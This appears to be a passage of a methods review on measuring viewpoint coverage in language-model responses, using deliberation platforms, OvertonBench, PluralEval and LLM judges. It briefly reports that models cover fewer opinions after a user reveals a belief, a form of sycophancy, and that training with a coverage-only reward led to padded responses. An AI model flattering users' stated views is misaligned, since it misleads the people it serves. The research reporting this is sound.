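All these comparisons are based on votes. Venkat's (2024) thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, instead reports a randomised controlled trial in which a nationally representative sample judged how well summaries represented their concerns. The trial compared Polis's own summary with one from a social-choice method and one from a method based on argumentation theory, which tries to avoid contradictions between statements within each perspective. The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

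This result is a reason not to rely on Polis's groups alone, but it doesn't count against choosing statements group by group, because both methods start from groups. Polis's summary uses whatever groups k-means finds, while the social-choice method treats any large enough set of people who agree on something as a group. The trial doesn't show which list is the most complete, since people can feel well represented by a summary that leaves out everybody else. Venkat also says the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real conversations.

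#### Statements that a model writes

Fish and colleagues have a language model write the statements, an approach they call generative social choice. The process starts from people's written opinions and builds the list one statement at a time. To represent 100 people with five statements, it first finds a statement that 20 of them would rate highly. It then sets those 20 people aside, finds a statement that suits 20 of the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement.

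The language model writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. Fish and colleagues prove that the final list satisfies balanced justified representation if the model does both perfectly. However, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves that a weaker form of the guarantee holds despite such errors, but weakens as they grow.

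A revised version of the 2023 paper reports a pilot from August 2024. In the pilot, 100 US residents wrote about their views on abortion, and the process turned these into five statements. Another 100 residents rated the statements, and Fish and colleagues matched 20 people from this second group to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it lower than "well".

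These figures are high partly because the matches were chosen after seeing the ratings. Fish and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, the model they used throughout, to write five statements directly from the opinions. With the same kind of matching, 78 people gave that list one of the top two ratings, so the more elaborate process did only slightly better.

The list shows why a good summary can still be an incomplete reference set. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. None called for making abortion a crime in all cases. The simpler GPT-4o list did include that position, and five people rated it "exceptionally" but gave a lower rating to the statement the process had matched them with. The guarantee applies to groups of 20, so five people are too few to violate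 it. But a tester who includes every view that 5% of people hold would want that position on the list.

Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the model's statements alongside their own, and the organisers would accept the model's list only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the list had failed to represent. A tester who uses model-written statements should do the same, because otherwise the list depends on one model's guess about what people would accept.

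### A recommended procedure

A tester can combine several selection rules. The most useful result is a main list of positions, a separate list of shared statements and a short list of rare views for someone to review. One person can read all the statements in a typical conversation in an afternoon, so the tester can use the rules as a guide and still read everything.

1. Sort the statements by whether they answer the test question. Two people should do this separately, without seeing the votes, and then discuss the cases on which they differ. Set aside statements that people could accept whatever their answer, and remove those on other subjects.

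2. Choose statements for each opinion group that passed the earlier checks. Go down the group's full ranking and keep every statement that answers the question, has at least ten votes from the group and has the support of most of its members. Don't stop at one per group or at Polis's limit of five. If a group only has statements that it rejects, look for one that explains what its members want instead.

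3. Find the people whom the list misses. Take the participants who voted on most of the chosen statements and agreed with none of them. Add the statement that the largest number of them support, provided that it answers the question, and repeat until no statement would reach another 5% of these voters. This applies the idea behind justified representation without giving the largest group extra places.

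4. Read everything else that answers the question, and add any position that is still missing and has the support of at least 5% of the people who voted on it. The previous step can't catch all of these. Someone who wants to ban cars may also have agreed with the charge as second best, so the vote data will show that person as already represented.

5. Put the shared statements in their own list. Rank the ones from the first step by group-informed consensus, and record how many people in each group agree. Label the list clearly and score it separately, so that a model can't make up for a missing position by mentioning something everybody wants.

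6. Flag the rare views. These include statements with less than 5% support or fewer than ten votes from people other than the author, as well as positions in statements that moderators rejected. A reviewer should check whether surveys, organisations or specialists support the view outside the conversation, and write down the reason for including it or leaving it out. Adding all of them would invite false balance. Dropping all of them would turn a lack of votes into a lack of supporters.

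For the car charge, the main list would contain S2 and S7 from group A, S3 from group B and S4 from group C. The tester would merge S2 and S7 into one entry because they express the same position. The shared list would contain S5, S1 and S6. A suggestion that only four residents support, such as paying people to give up their cars, would go to the reviewer.

The response that avoids the question now gets 0/3 for positions and 3/3 for shared concerns. The response that gives both sides and the ban gets 3/3 for positions and 0/3 for shared concerns. If the tester had put all six entries in one list, both responses would have scored 3/6.

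## Merging statements into distinct viewpoints and checking for missing ones

S2 and S7 were easy to merge because both plainly call for the charge. In a real conversation, a dozen statements may express one position in different words, while others combine two positions or make no sense without the prompt. The tester has to edit them into a list that contains each viewpoint once, then check for missing viewpoints.

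### From a statement to an entry

Some statements with two ideas get past the moderators. Suppose 70% of voters agreed with "The city should charge drivers and spend the money on buses." The tester can split this into a position on the charge and a request about the revenue. People who agreed presumably accept both halves, so support for each half is probably at least 70%, but the tester needs votes on other statements to find out how much higher it is. "Charge drivers, but only if disabled people are exempt" should stay whole because the condition is part of the position.

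Like Remesh answers, some Polis statements need rewriting as full sentences. "Start it within a year" has to become "The city should start a daily charge for driving in the centre within a year." The tester should add only what the prompt or the introductory text supplied, and should not invent a reason, because votes on short statements rarely show why people agree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* similarly criticises such tools because they may miss the reasoning behind people's views. If the tester invents a reason, a model that gives a different reason for the same position could lose credit.

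Every entry should keep its original statements and their votes, so that someone else can undo a bad edit.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry | The city should charge people for driving in the centre |
| Original statements | S2, "Start the charge within a year"; S7, "A charge is the fairest way to cut traffic" |
| Agreement | S2: 56 of 100; S7: 55 of 100, with the figures for each group |
| Edits | Left out the deadline in S2 and the comparison in S7 |
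| Who decided | Two editors, with a note of any disagreement |

To measure support for a merged entry, the tester can use the vote matrix to count the residents who agreed with at least one of the two statements, rather than adding or averaging these figures. That count could be anywhere from 59 to 72, and it tends to rise with each paraphrase, because people get another chance to agree. Having a panel vote on the merged wording gives a better figure, but Collective Constitutional AI did not include this step.

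### Similar words and similar votes

Two statements belong together if it is hard to imagine someone who accepts one and rejects the other. Votes can test that judgement. The invented pairs below show the results for 40 residents who voted on both statements in each pair.

| Statements | Residents who voted the same way on both | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "A charge would bring more shoppers into the centre" / "A charge would bring fewer shoppers into the centre" | 3 | Keep apart |
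| "Drivers should pay a daily fee to enter the centre" / "Make motorists cough up for clogging our streets" | 37 | Merge |
| "The charge punishes people who must drive" / "The council only wants our money" | 36 | Keep apart |

A program that merged statements by their wording would probably combine the first pair and miss the second, whose statements share hardly any words. Votes aren't enough either. In the third pair, mostly the same people accept both objections, but one concerns fairness to drivers and the other the council's motives, so a response could include one and omit the other.

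Popular statements also get similar votes by chance. With 86% support for more buses and 93% for publishing the revenue, about 81% of residents would vote the same way on both even if the two opinions were unrelated. The tester should compare the actual overlap with this figure. In a typical open-ended conversation, only about eight people will have voted on both statements, so the tester can often compare only the agreement rates in each opinion group.

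Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, measured how badly text similarity can fail as a guide to opinion. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers that programs can compare, as STUMP does to predict Remesh votes. Even so, embeddings looked like a fair guide to opinion in Polis and Remesh data, where people were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the statements closest to their own writing than of the most distant ones.

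The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' statements in two ways, once with the same words but the opposite opinion, and once with the same opinion in other words. A good similarity measure should place the rewording closer to the original than the reversal. Four widely used embedding models did so in 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of 875 cases. For one statement, which said that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, even the model that did best overall gave the reversal a higher similarity score (0.87) than the rewording (0.82).

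These cases are deliberately difficult, and most pairs in a real conversation will be easier, but opposing slogans often share their wording. Blair and colleagues found that votes can correct the problem. When they used votes on the topic to learn which parts of the embedding mattered, the same example scored −0.74 for the reversed version and 0.99 for the rewording. Without such a correction, a tester should use embeddings only to suggest pairs to read. Even rough suggestions save time, because a conversation with 128 statements has 8,128 possible pairs.

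### Language models that count and merge opinions

A large language model given two statements together will usually detect that one contains "more" and the other "fewer". Its typical mistake is to treat paraphrases as separate opinions.

In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating site that lists arguments for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five ways in the style of Reddit comments. Then they joined several of these rewrites into one text and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions it contained. One text had eight passages but only four distinct opinions, with four of the passages making the same point about schools enforcing conformity.

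The best model gave the exact number of opinions for 36.2% of the texts, and the models tended to count too many. On the 47 texts that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. People were right only 44% of the time, and both they and the best models were off by about one opinion on average. Deciding where one opinion ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement, so two editors should merge the statements separately and compare their lists.

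In another test, the models had to match a rewritten argument to the original opinion. The best model was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people. The models usually identified the correct side of the debate but confused similar opinions, such as "trophy hunting helps conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities". They also had trouble with arguments that begin with a concession, so a statement like "Some people have to drive, but the city should still charge them" could be listed under the wrong side.

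These tests used models from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones may do much better. The rewritten arguments were also around 100 words long, far longer than a Polis statement. Still, a tester who lets a model merge statements should first check the finished list for duplicates, which distort coverage but are easy to spot.

### Summaries and the Bowling Green conversation

Summarising goes further than merging because a summary can leave statements out. In 2023, pilot experiments with Claude convinced Small and colleagues that model summaries could help the public make sense of a conversation. They also found that limits on how much text the model could read at once significantly affected the quality of the results. Those limits matter less now, but a model that can read every statement may not use them all.

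The best-known application is a conversation in Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County, Kentucky, which was much larger than the one from 2018. Over 33 days in February and March 2025, 7,890 residents responded 1,034,868 times on Polis, according to Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*. Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software summarised the ideas, puts their number at 3,940 in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. If every response was a vote, the average idea got about 263 votes, and the average participant voted on only about 3% of the ideas.

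Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how Jigsaw's Sensemaker software used Google's Gemini models to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. These group ideas by subject rather than by viewpoint, so the 209 ideas in "Roads & Traffic", for example, may contradict each other. Views on one question can also be split between topics. Polygraph lists 21 ideas about homelessness under housing and 59 about homelessness and social services under public safety, so a tester interested in homelessness would have to search both.

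Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* explains how the software writes its summaries. For each subtopic, the model identifies up to five themes from the text of the statements, without using the votes. Separately, the software uses only the votes to pick statements that show common ground or differences of opinion, and the model summarises those. The software excludes statements with fewer than 20 votes from this second part.

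A rare view can disappear in several ways here. The largest subtopic, entertainment venues and activities, has 330 ideas, so if the model stopped at five themes, each would cover an average of 66. An unpopular idea that causes little disagreement counts as neither common ground nor a difference of opinion. The overview at the top uses only the themes, not the sections on agreement and disagreement.

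Jigsaw checked the summaries for hallucinations, meaning claims that the statements don't support, and found that the software put statements in the same topics about 90% of the time when run again. Neither check would reveal an omission, because a summary can be accurate and consistent while leaving out the same view every time. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that 90% of the local leaders surveyed said they understood better what the community wanted, and that they estimated the report had saved them an average of 28 days. This is good evidence that the report was useful to people planning for the county, but they weren't looking for every position on a question, so it doesn't show that no views were missing.

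A later version of Jigsaw's tools is closer to what a tester needs. It sorts quotations into opinions within each topic and keeps the participant's number and original text with them. Responses that fit nowhere else go into a category called "Other". The recommended next steps leave this category out, but a tester should read it first because an unusual view may well end up there.

The tools can also write new propositions and rank them with a "simulated jury", in which a model predicts who would agree. Jigsaw suggests polling real people on the results afterwards, and testers should do so.

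### How much minority opinion summaries lose

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares how well summaries by 18 models represent common and unusual opinions. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most Americans' views. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

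Every summarising model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

These gaps look small, but the overall scores of the best and worst models were only about 0.07 apart. The gaps are also averages over many opinions, so they can't show how many views a summary left out completely. The two definitions of a minority picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One person made the unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't claim to be in a minority. Others felt alone with opinions that were quite common. The scoring model agreed only moderately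 with human raters, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between models.

Scores improved as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving at around 100. *REFER* (Huang and Fayek, 2025) found that asking models to think in terms of how often each opinion occurs made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. That may help someone who needs a summary, but for a reference set it is safer not to ask for one. The tester can give the model statements in batches of fewer than 100 and have it assign each one, by number, to an entry or to a list of leftovers. A count then shows whether any statements are missing. Running the process several times is affordable, since Jigsaw put the cost of analysing about 1,000 statements at under a dollar in April 2025.

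### Statements that nobody wrote

Models can also write a new statement for a whole group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind researchers. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

Each participant privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model wrote several possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The participants then ranked the top statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the machine used their criticisms to write revised versions. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

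The machine's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. So the objection to using these statements in a reference set isn't that they ignore minorities.

A statement can combine several people's opinions without matching any of them. Suppose two residents want the car charge, two oppose it and one wants to ban cars. All five might accept "The city should cut traffic in ways that are fair to people who depend on their cars," but none of them began with that view, and it leaves out what they disagreed about. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it reflects a fair process, even if they don't agree with all of it.

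Participants' endorsement of a group statement is still some evidence that it expresses their view. In two thirds of the rounds, they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But they said this after reading and criticising the machine's text, and the discussions often changed people's minds. A tester who wants to know what people thought beforehand should use the original opinions, which averaged 65 words and usually gave reasons. Testers can add a group statement to the list if people who took no part in the discussion say it expresses their own view.

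### Checking for missing viewpoints

The editing so far can only arrange views that people expressed. The following checks estimate how much is missing, but none of them can detect every kind of gap.

#### Hold out some participants

Before anyone starts writing the list of viewpoints, the tester sets aside a random fifth of the participants, with all their statements and votes. Once the list is finished, two people who didn't write it compare the held-out statements with its entries.

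Suppose 250 people answered an open question about the car charge and the tester held out 50 of them. Those 50 people express 60 views, counting each view once per person, and 57 of those are already on the list. That is 95%, although with so few views the true figure could be from about 86% to 99%. The tester then adds the three missing views. Majer and colleagues used a related method on book reviews, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), comparing what models wrote with equally large held-out samples of human writing.

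This check works best when everybody writes, as on Remesh. In the Uber conversation on Polis, only about 100 people wrote statements, so holding out a fifth of them would give only about 20 people to check against. Votes can't replace written statements, because people can agree with a statement that doesn't express their own view. The check also can't find views that the prompt discouraged everyone from writing, since the held-out people answered the same prompt.

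#### Count the views that only one person expressed

If many viewpoints on the list come from a single person, there are probably others that nobody happened to mention. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking, turns this into a number:

chance that the next view is new ≈ viewpoints that one person expressed ÷ all views expressed

Each view counts once per person. Suppose the tester reduces 200 views to 14 viewpoints, and six of those viewpoints each came from only one person. The estimated chance that a view from another participant would be missing from the list is then 6/200, or 3%.

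This doesn't mean that 3% of viewpoints are missing. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for their number:

missing viewpoints ≥ (viewpoints from one person)² ÷ (2 × viewpoints from exactly two people)

If exactly two people expressed each of three viewpoints, the result is 36/6, or at least six missing viewpoints. Together, the six missing viewpoints would make up about 3% of what people write, or half a percent each if they were equally common.

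Both figures depend on careful merging. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from public comments on US regulations, sorts 10.79 million comments by near-identical wording into 7.94 million groups, 98.7% of which contain a single comment. Applying the formula to these groups would give a 73% chance that the next comment was "new". Most of those comments surely don't contain a new opinion, though the estimate may be fair for new wording. A model that splits paraphrases into separate viewpoints causes the same error on a smaller scale.

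Polis also makes the estimate too high, because it asks participants for something new and moderators reject duplicates. The tester should therefore count rejected duplicates and leave out the convener's seed statements. The formula assumes that the next person comes from the same population as earlier participants, so it can't account for people the invitation never reached.

#### Read what participants could not vote on

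In the conversations that Gelauff studied, participants had access to less than half of the statements that people had written. The tester should compare the rejected and barely seen statements with the finished list, or a random sample of them if there are too many to read. If a random sample of 100 rejected statements contains nothing new, it is reasonably safe to assume that at most 3% of all the rejected statements contain something new. With 3,000 rejected statements, that could still mean 90 with something new in them.

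Such a review can restore a position that a moderator removed, but it can't show how many people would have supported it. It also can't find opinions that people didn't submit because they expected a moderator or other participants to object.

#### Compare the participants with the target population

The tester should compare participants with official figures on age, region, education and anything else that affects opinion on the question, such as car ownership. Asking participants one question from a recent population survey is an even better check. If 40% of the city's residents oppose the charge in the survey but only 15% of participants do, some of the opponents' arguments are probably missing from the conversation.

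Conveners have to plan ahead if they want to check whether participants resemble the local population. In Bowling Green, they publicised the conversation in churches and mosques and with material in several languages, but they stored no demographic data, so nobody can now check whether the 7,890 participants resembled the county's population.

Even if participants match the population perfectly on age and region, some views may be missing. Suppose 2% of the population hold a view, and 300 people take part in a Polis conversation in which one in ten writes a statement. If people with that view are as likely to join and write as everyone else, there is a 55% chance that none of them writes a statement. People who distrust the council or work nights may be less likely to take part, and those who do may think differently from those who stay away.

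#### Look outside the conversation

No calculation on the platform's data can reveal the views of people who never took part, so the tester has to look for those views in surveys with open questions, letters to the council, statements by organisations and interviews with people who declined the invitation. For the car charge, a few conversations with night-shift workers could be more useful than another thousand votes from existing participants.

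A language model can suggest whom to ask. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used one to speak for absent groups in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered but was sometimes too general. A view suggested this way is a reason to look for people who hold it, and it should stay off the main list until the tester finds some.

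## Testing model responses against viewpoints found by voting

Once testers have a list of viewpoints, they need a way to determine which of them a response represents. People who hold each view can rate the response, or a language model can compare it with the list. The two methods can produce different results for the same response.

### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used ratings for OvertonBench, the test they built around their coverage formula. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions drawn at random from a set of 60, so about 60 people answered each question. Fifteen of the questions are about political issues, such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 are about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in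 old age.

For each question, participants took three steps on deliberation.io:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models in random order and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The earliest participants had few statements to vote on, so the researchers seeded each political question with ten opinions from a pilot study and each of the other questions with eight model-written opinions.

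The software then grouped participants by their votes, using a modified version of the Polis method. This version leaves missing votes blank and compares two people only on statements both voted on. It splits off people who are far from every group, merges groups that are very similar, and allows at most 10 or 20 groups. For each question, the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings, each from five starting points, and kept the result with the highest silhouette score.

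Each group stands for one viewpoint, which counts as covered if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). This is stricter than the formal definition, which requires only that a majority of the people who hold the view feel represented. If three people rate a response 5 and two rate it 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4. The average can't reach 4 unless at least half the group give a 4 or 5.

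### The scores

The table gives the scores after an adjustment for how difficult each question was. The last two columns are unweighted.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Everyday values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
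| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The paper summarises the unweighted scores as ranging from 0.35 to 0.41. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, and only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of questions. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the political questions, where o4-mini did best.

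Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.69, or 0.77 with weights. Almost a third of the viewpoints therefore belonged to groups that no response satisfied. Satisfying only the largest group on each question would give a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored below that.

The maximum score is 1.0, but nobody has shown that a response can reach it. The fully pluralistic response in the researchers' example is hypothetical, so no participant rated it. Someone with firm opinions might well rate a balanced response 3 because most of it argues for other positions. A tester could check this by writing a response that states every viewpoint and having the same participants rate it.

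Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study of political slant. Across seven models, the ones people considered less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but it is plausible that some seemed neutral because they said little, as in the response that avoided the question about the car charge.

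### Whether the groups are viewpoints

The main evidence for treating these groups as viewpoints is how their members voted. Excluding groups of one, people approved of 85% of statements by others in their group and 49% of statements by people outside it. They disapproved of 6% and 38% respectively.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the software formed the groups from the same votes. Some gap would appear even if people had voted at random, because the method groups people who happen to agree. A better test would hide some votes, form the groups from the rest, and compare approval rates on the hidden votes. The average silhouette score was 0.38, which the researchers describe as moderate separation. This score is somewhat inflated because they kept the best of many settings for each question.

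The votes are sparse too. If everyone stopped at the minimum of ten votes, two participants would have voted on only about two of the same statements. The position of a one-person group may be based on only ten votes, while a large group's average position is based on the votes of many people.

The settings allowed one-person groups. Among about 60 people, the software found an average of 7.1 groups for each everyday question and 9.6 for each political one. The paper describes tiny groups as rare, but its results for the individual political questions suggest otherwise. Those results list each model's plain and weighted coverage, which readers can use to work out many of the group sizes.

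On diversity programmes, for example, participants fell into four groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of them, for a plain score of 0.25 and a weighted score of 0.017, because that group contained one of the 60 participants. If that person had rated the response 3 instead of 4 or 5, both scores would have been zero.

The same calculation gives a minimum number of one-person groups for other questions.

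| Political question | Groups | One-person groups (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Firing government workers | 19 | 12 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | 11 |
| Death penalty | 9 | 4 |
| Russia as an ally | 8 | 4 |
| Diversity programmes | 4 | 1 |
| Trans rights | 3 | 1 |

At least 12 of the 15 political questions have a one-person group, and at least 43 of their 144 groups consist of one person. These counts were calculated from the published results, and the researchers do not report them.

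One-person groups can distort the scores in either direction. On the Russia question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 0.50, although the groups Claude covered contained four people in total and the groups Llama 4 covered contained 51. On conversion therapy, Claude covered groups containing 50 of the 61 participants but scored only 0.15, because each of the other 11 people counted as a separate viewpoint. If every group had to have at least two members, Claude's score on the Russia question would fall to zero, and all eight models would score 1.0 on conversion therapy.

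The 4-point threshold also affects small and large groups differently. Suppose half the people in every group would rate a response 4 or 5, but the average rating is 3.3. A one-person group then has an even chance of reaching the threshold, while a group of 40 has almost none. In practice, larger groups gave slightly higher ratings, which partly offsets this.

A tester should send a one-person group to a reviewer, along with the other rare views, before counting it. There is a reasonable argument for keeping these groups, because the researchers wanted to catch real minority views and a single participant may speak for many people elsewhere. But if one person in 60 holds a view, its share of the population could be anything from less than 0.1% to about 9%, and it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from an unusual set of ten votes.

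Weighted scores are less sensitive to these groups but very sensitive to the largest one. The question about carbon emissions shows both effects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use it as an example on a project poster, with groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. o4-mini satisfied only the group of 49, so its plain score on the poster is 0.33. The paper lists four groups for this question and gives o4-mini 0.25, so the poster apparently leaves out a group of one. Including that one person lowers the plain score by 0.08. If the largest group's average had been just under 4, o4-mini's weighted score would have dropped from 0.80 to zero.

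### Viewpoints without votes

PluralEval takes its viewpoints from Reddit comments. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They collected about 1,200 threads on subjective questions, split the comments into single claims, and grouped the claims that express the same opinion. A language model then judges which of these opinions appear in a response.

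Testing another response takes very little work because no participant has to rate it, so Mundada and colleagues could vary the prompt. They found that models covered fewer opinions once the user had revealed a belief, which is a form of sycophancy. OvertonBench would need new ratings for every version of the prompt to detect this.

One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that, without votes, the method mostly records whether an opinion is present, so an opinion that appears in a few comments counts about as much as a very popular one. Reddit has upvotes, but they don't show how many readers disagree or whether the same people support two opinions.

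Reviewers also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and asked for evidence that the matching was reliable. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe the results as specific to Reddit, and said they had since checked the matching against human judgements and their findings held up. The method can use other sources, so a tester could apply it to statements from Polis or Remesh.

| | OvertonBench | PluralEval |
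|---|---|---|
| Source of the viewpoints | People who voted alike | Claims in written comments |
| How many people hold each view | Rough estimate | Not measured |
| Whether those people feel represented | Yes | No |
| Which claims a response leaves out | Not directly | Yes |
| Views that combine two positions | Can form a separate group | May end up as two separate claims |
| Testing a new response | New ratings or predicted ones | A language model only |

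An OvertonBench group has no agreed statement of its view, so a developer who learns that a response missed group 3 still has to read its members' statements to find out what they think. PluralEval identifies the missing claim but can't show whether adding it would satisfy the people who hold it. The reference set from the earlier sections combines written entries with the votes behind them, and a tester can then ask some of the people who hold each view to check the results.

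### Judges that predict ratings

Collecting ratings for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. For each participant, the model was given the person's written opinion and their ratings of seven responses, then predicted the eighth rating. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so using the language model improved accuracy only slightly.

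The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven models, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores for the models and the human scores.

Seven of the eight models therefore keep their order however bad the predictions are. Putting the eighth in a random place would give an average correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26. This rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge scored 0.10 too high. We also calculated these three figures ourselves, the last two from the scores in the paper.

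The judge may still be useful for narrowing down many versions of a model before people rate the best few, as the researchers suggest. Three of its top four models were also in the top four by human ratings. But it can't tell apart models whose scores differ by a few hundredths. It also relies on ratings people have already given to other responses to the same question, so it can't replace the first round of human ratings on a new topic.

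Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the judge to score three models that the participants had not rated. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. The figures for the original eight models almost exactly match their human scores, so the comparison seems to mix the judge's predictions with human ratings. Of the three added models, only Gemini 3 Pro has a score that differs from o4-mini's by more than the judge's largest known error. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

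### Judges that match text

A judge can instead check whether the response contains each entry on the list. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another, to count how many listed values a response reflected. For a question about taking down a website, one listed value was free speech. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried entailment early in their project but dropped it because it failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims. Current language models should handle both better, but the results still depend on the rule for what counts as a match.

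*DOCKET* shows how the rule for matching claims affects which viewpoints count as covered. For each claim in a model's comment on a proposed regulation, software finds the three most similar human claims. A language model then judges only those pairs, so a human claim that never ranks in the top three can't count as covered.

The length of each list also limits how much a model can cover. In the same benchmark, 12 human comments contain about 80 ways of framing an issue, and one model-written comment contains about 15. If each of the model's framings could match only one human framing, the comment could cover at most 19% of the human framings. After the researchers merged the 80 human framings into 13 clusters, the same comment could in principle cover every cluster.

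Matching and ratings also measure different things. Suppose a response to the car-charge question includes the sentence "Some drivers complain that the charge is unfair, but they can simply take the bus." A judge looking for a mention would probably count the objection as covered, but people who hold it would probably give the response a low rating. Conversely, opponents of the charge might give a courteous, general response a 4 for its tone even though it never states their argument.

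A tester should give the judge three verdicts to choose from for each viewpoint: the response states it fairly, mentions it only to dismiss it, or leaves it out. The judge should also copy the sentence it relied on, so that a person can check the verdict. Arguments that begin with a concession need particular attention, since Nie and colleagues found that models often misread them.

People who hold the views should check a sample of the verdicts. The tester can use the results to correct the average score:

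corrected coverage = (reported coverage − false credit rate) ÷ (detection rate − false credit rate)

The detection rate is the share of represented views that the judge finds, and the false credit rate is the share of missing views that it wrongly counts as covered. If the judge reports coverage of 0.50, finds 90% of the represented views and wrongly credits 20% of the missing ones, the corrected figure is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.43. The correction works for an average over many responses, but it can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

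### How scoring rules change the ranking

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes training small models to cover more perspectives. During training, a model received a reward for matching perspectives on a reference list and a smaller reward for keeping its own perspectives distinct. The researchers scored the results in several ways, including an entailment test and an adjusted version of OvertonBench.

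| Model | Entailment score (out of 100) | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |

The small trained models score highest on entailment, but GPT-5.4 scores highest on OvertonBench, where the trained Qwen2.5-3B comes last. One likely reason is that the entailment test uses the same kind of reference list as the training, made up of perspectives that a language model generated and people then reviewed, whereas OvertonBench's viewpoints come from participants' votes.

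The adjusted version also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5.4's 0.441 can't be compared directly with the 0.417 that DeepSeek V3 got from human ratings. The model, the instruction to give several perspectives and the judge may each account for some of the difference.

A rule that rewards only coverage can also lead to padding. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct perspectives, the model's responses kept getting longer during training, but coverage did not improve. Removing the matching rule, which pairs each perspective in a response with at most one on the list, had a larger effect. Trained without it, the same model had an entailment score of 39.4 instead of 54.6 on questions with five reference perspectives.

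### What to report

A coverage score is hard to interpret without the choices behind it. A tester should publish:

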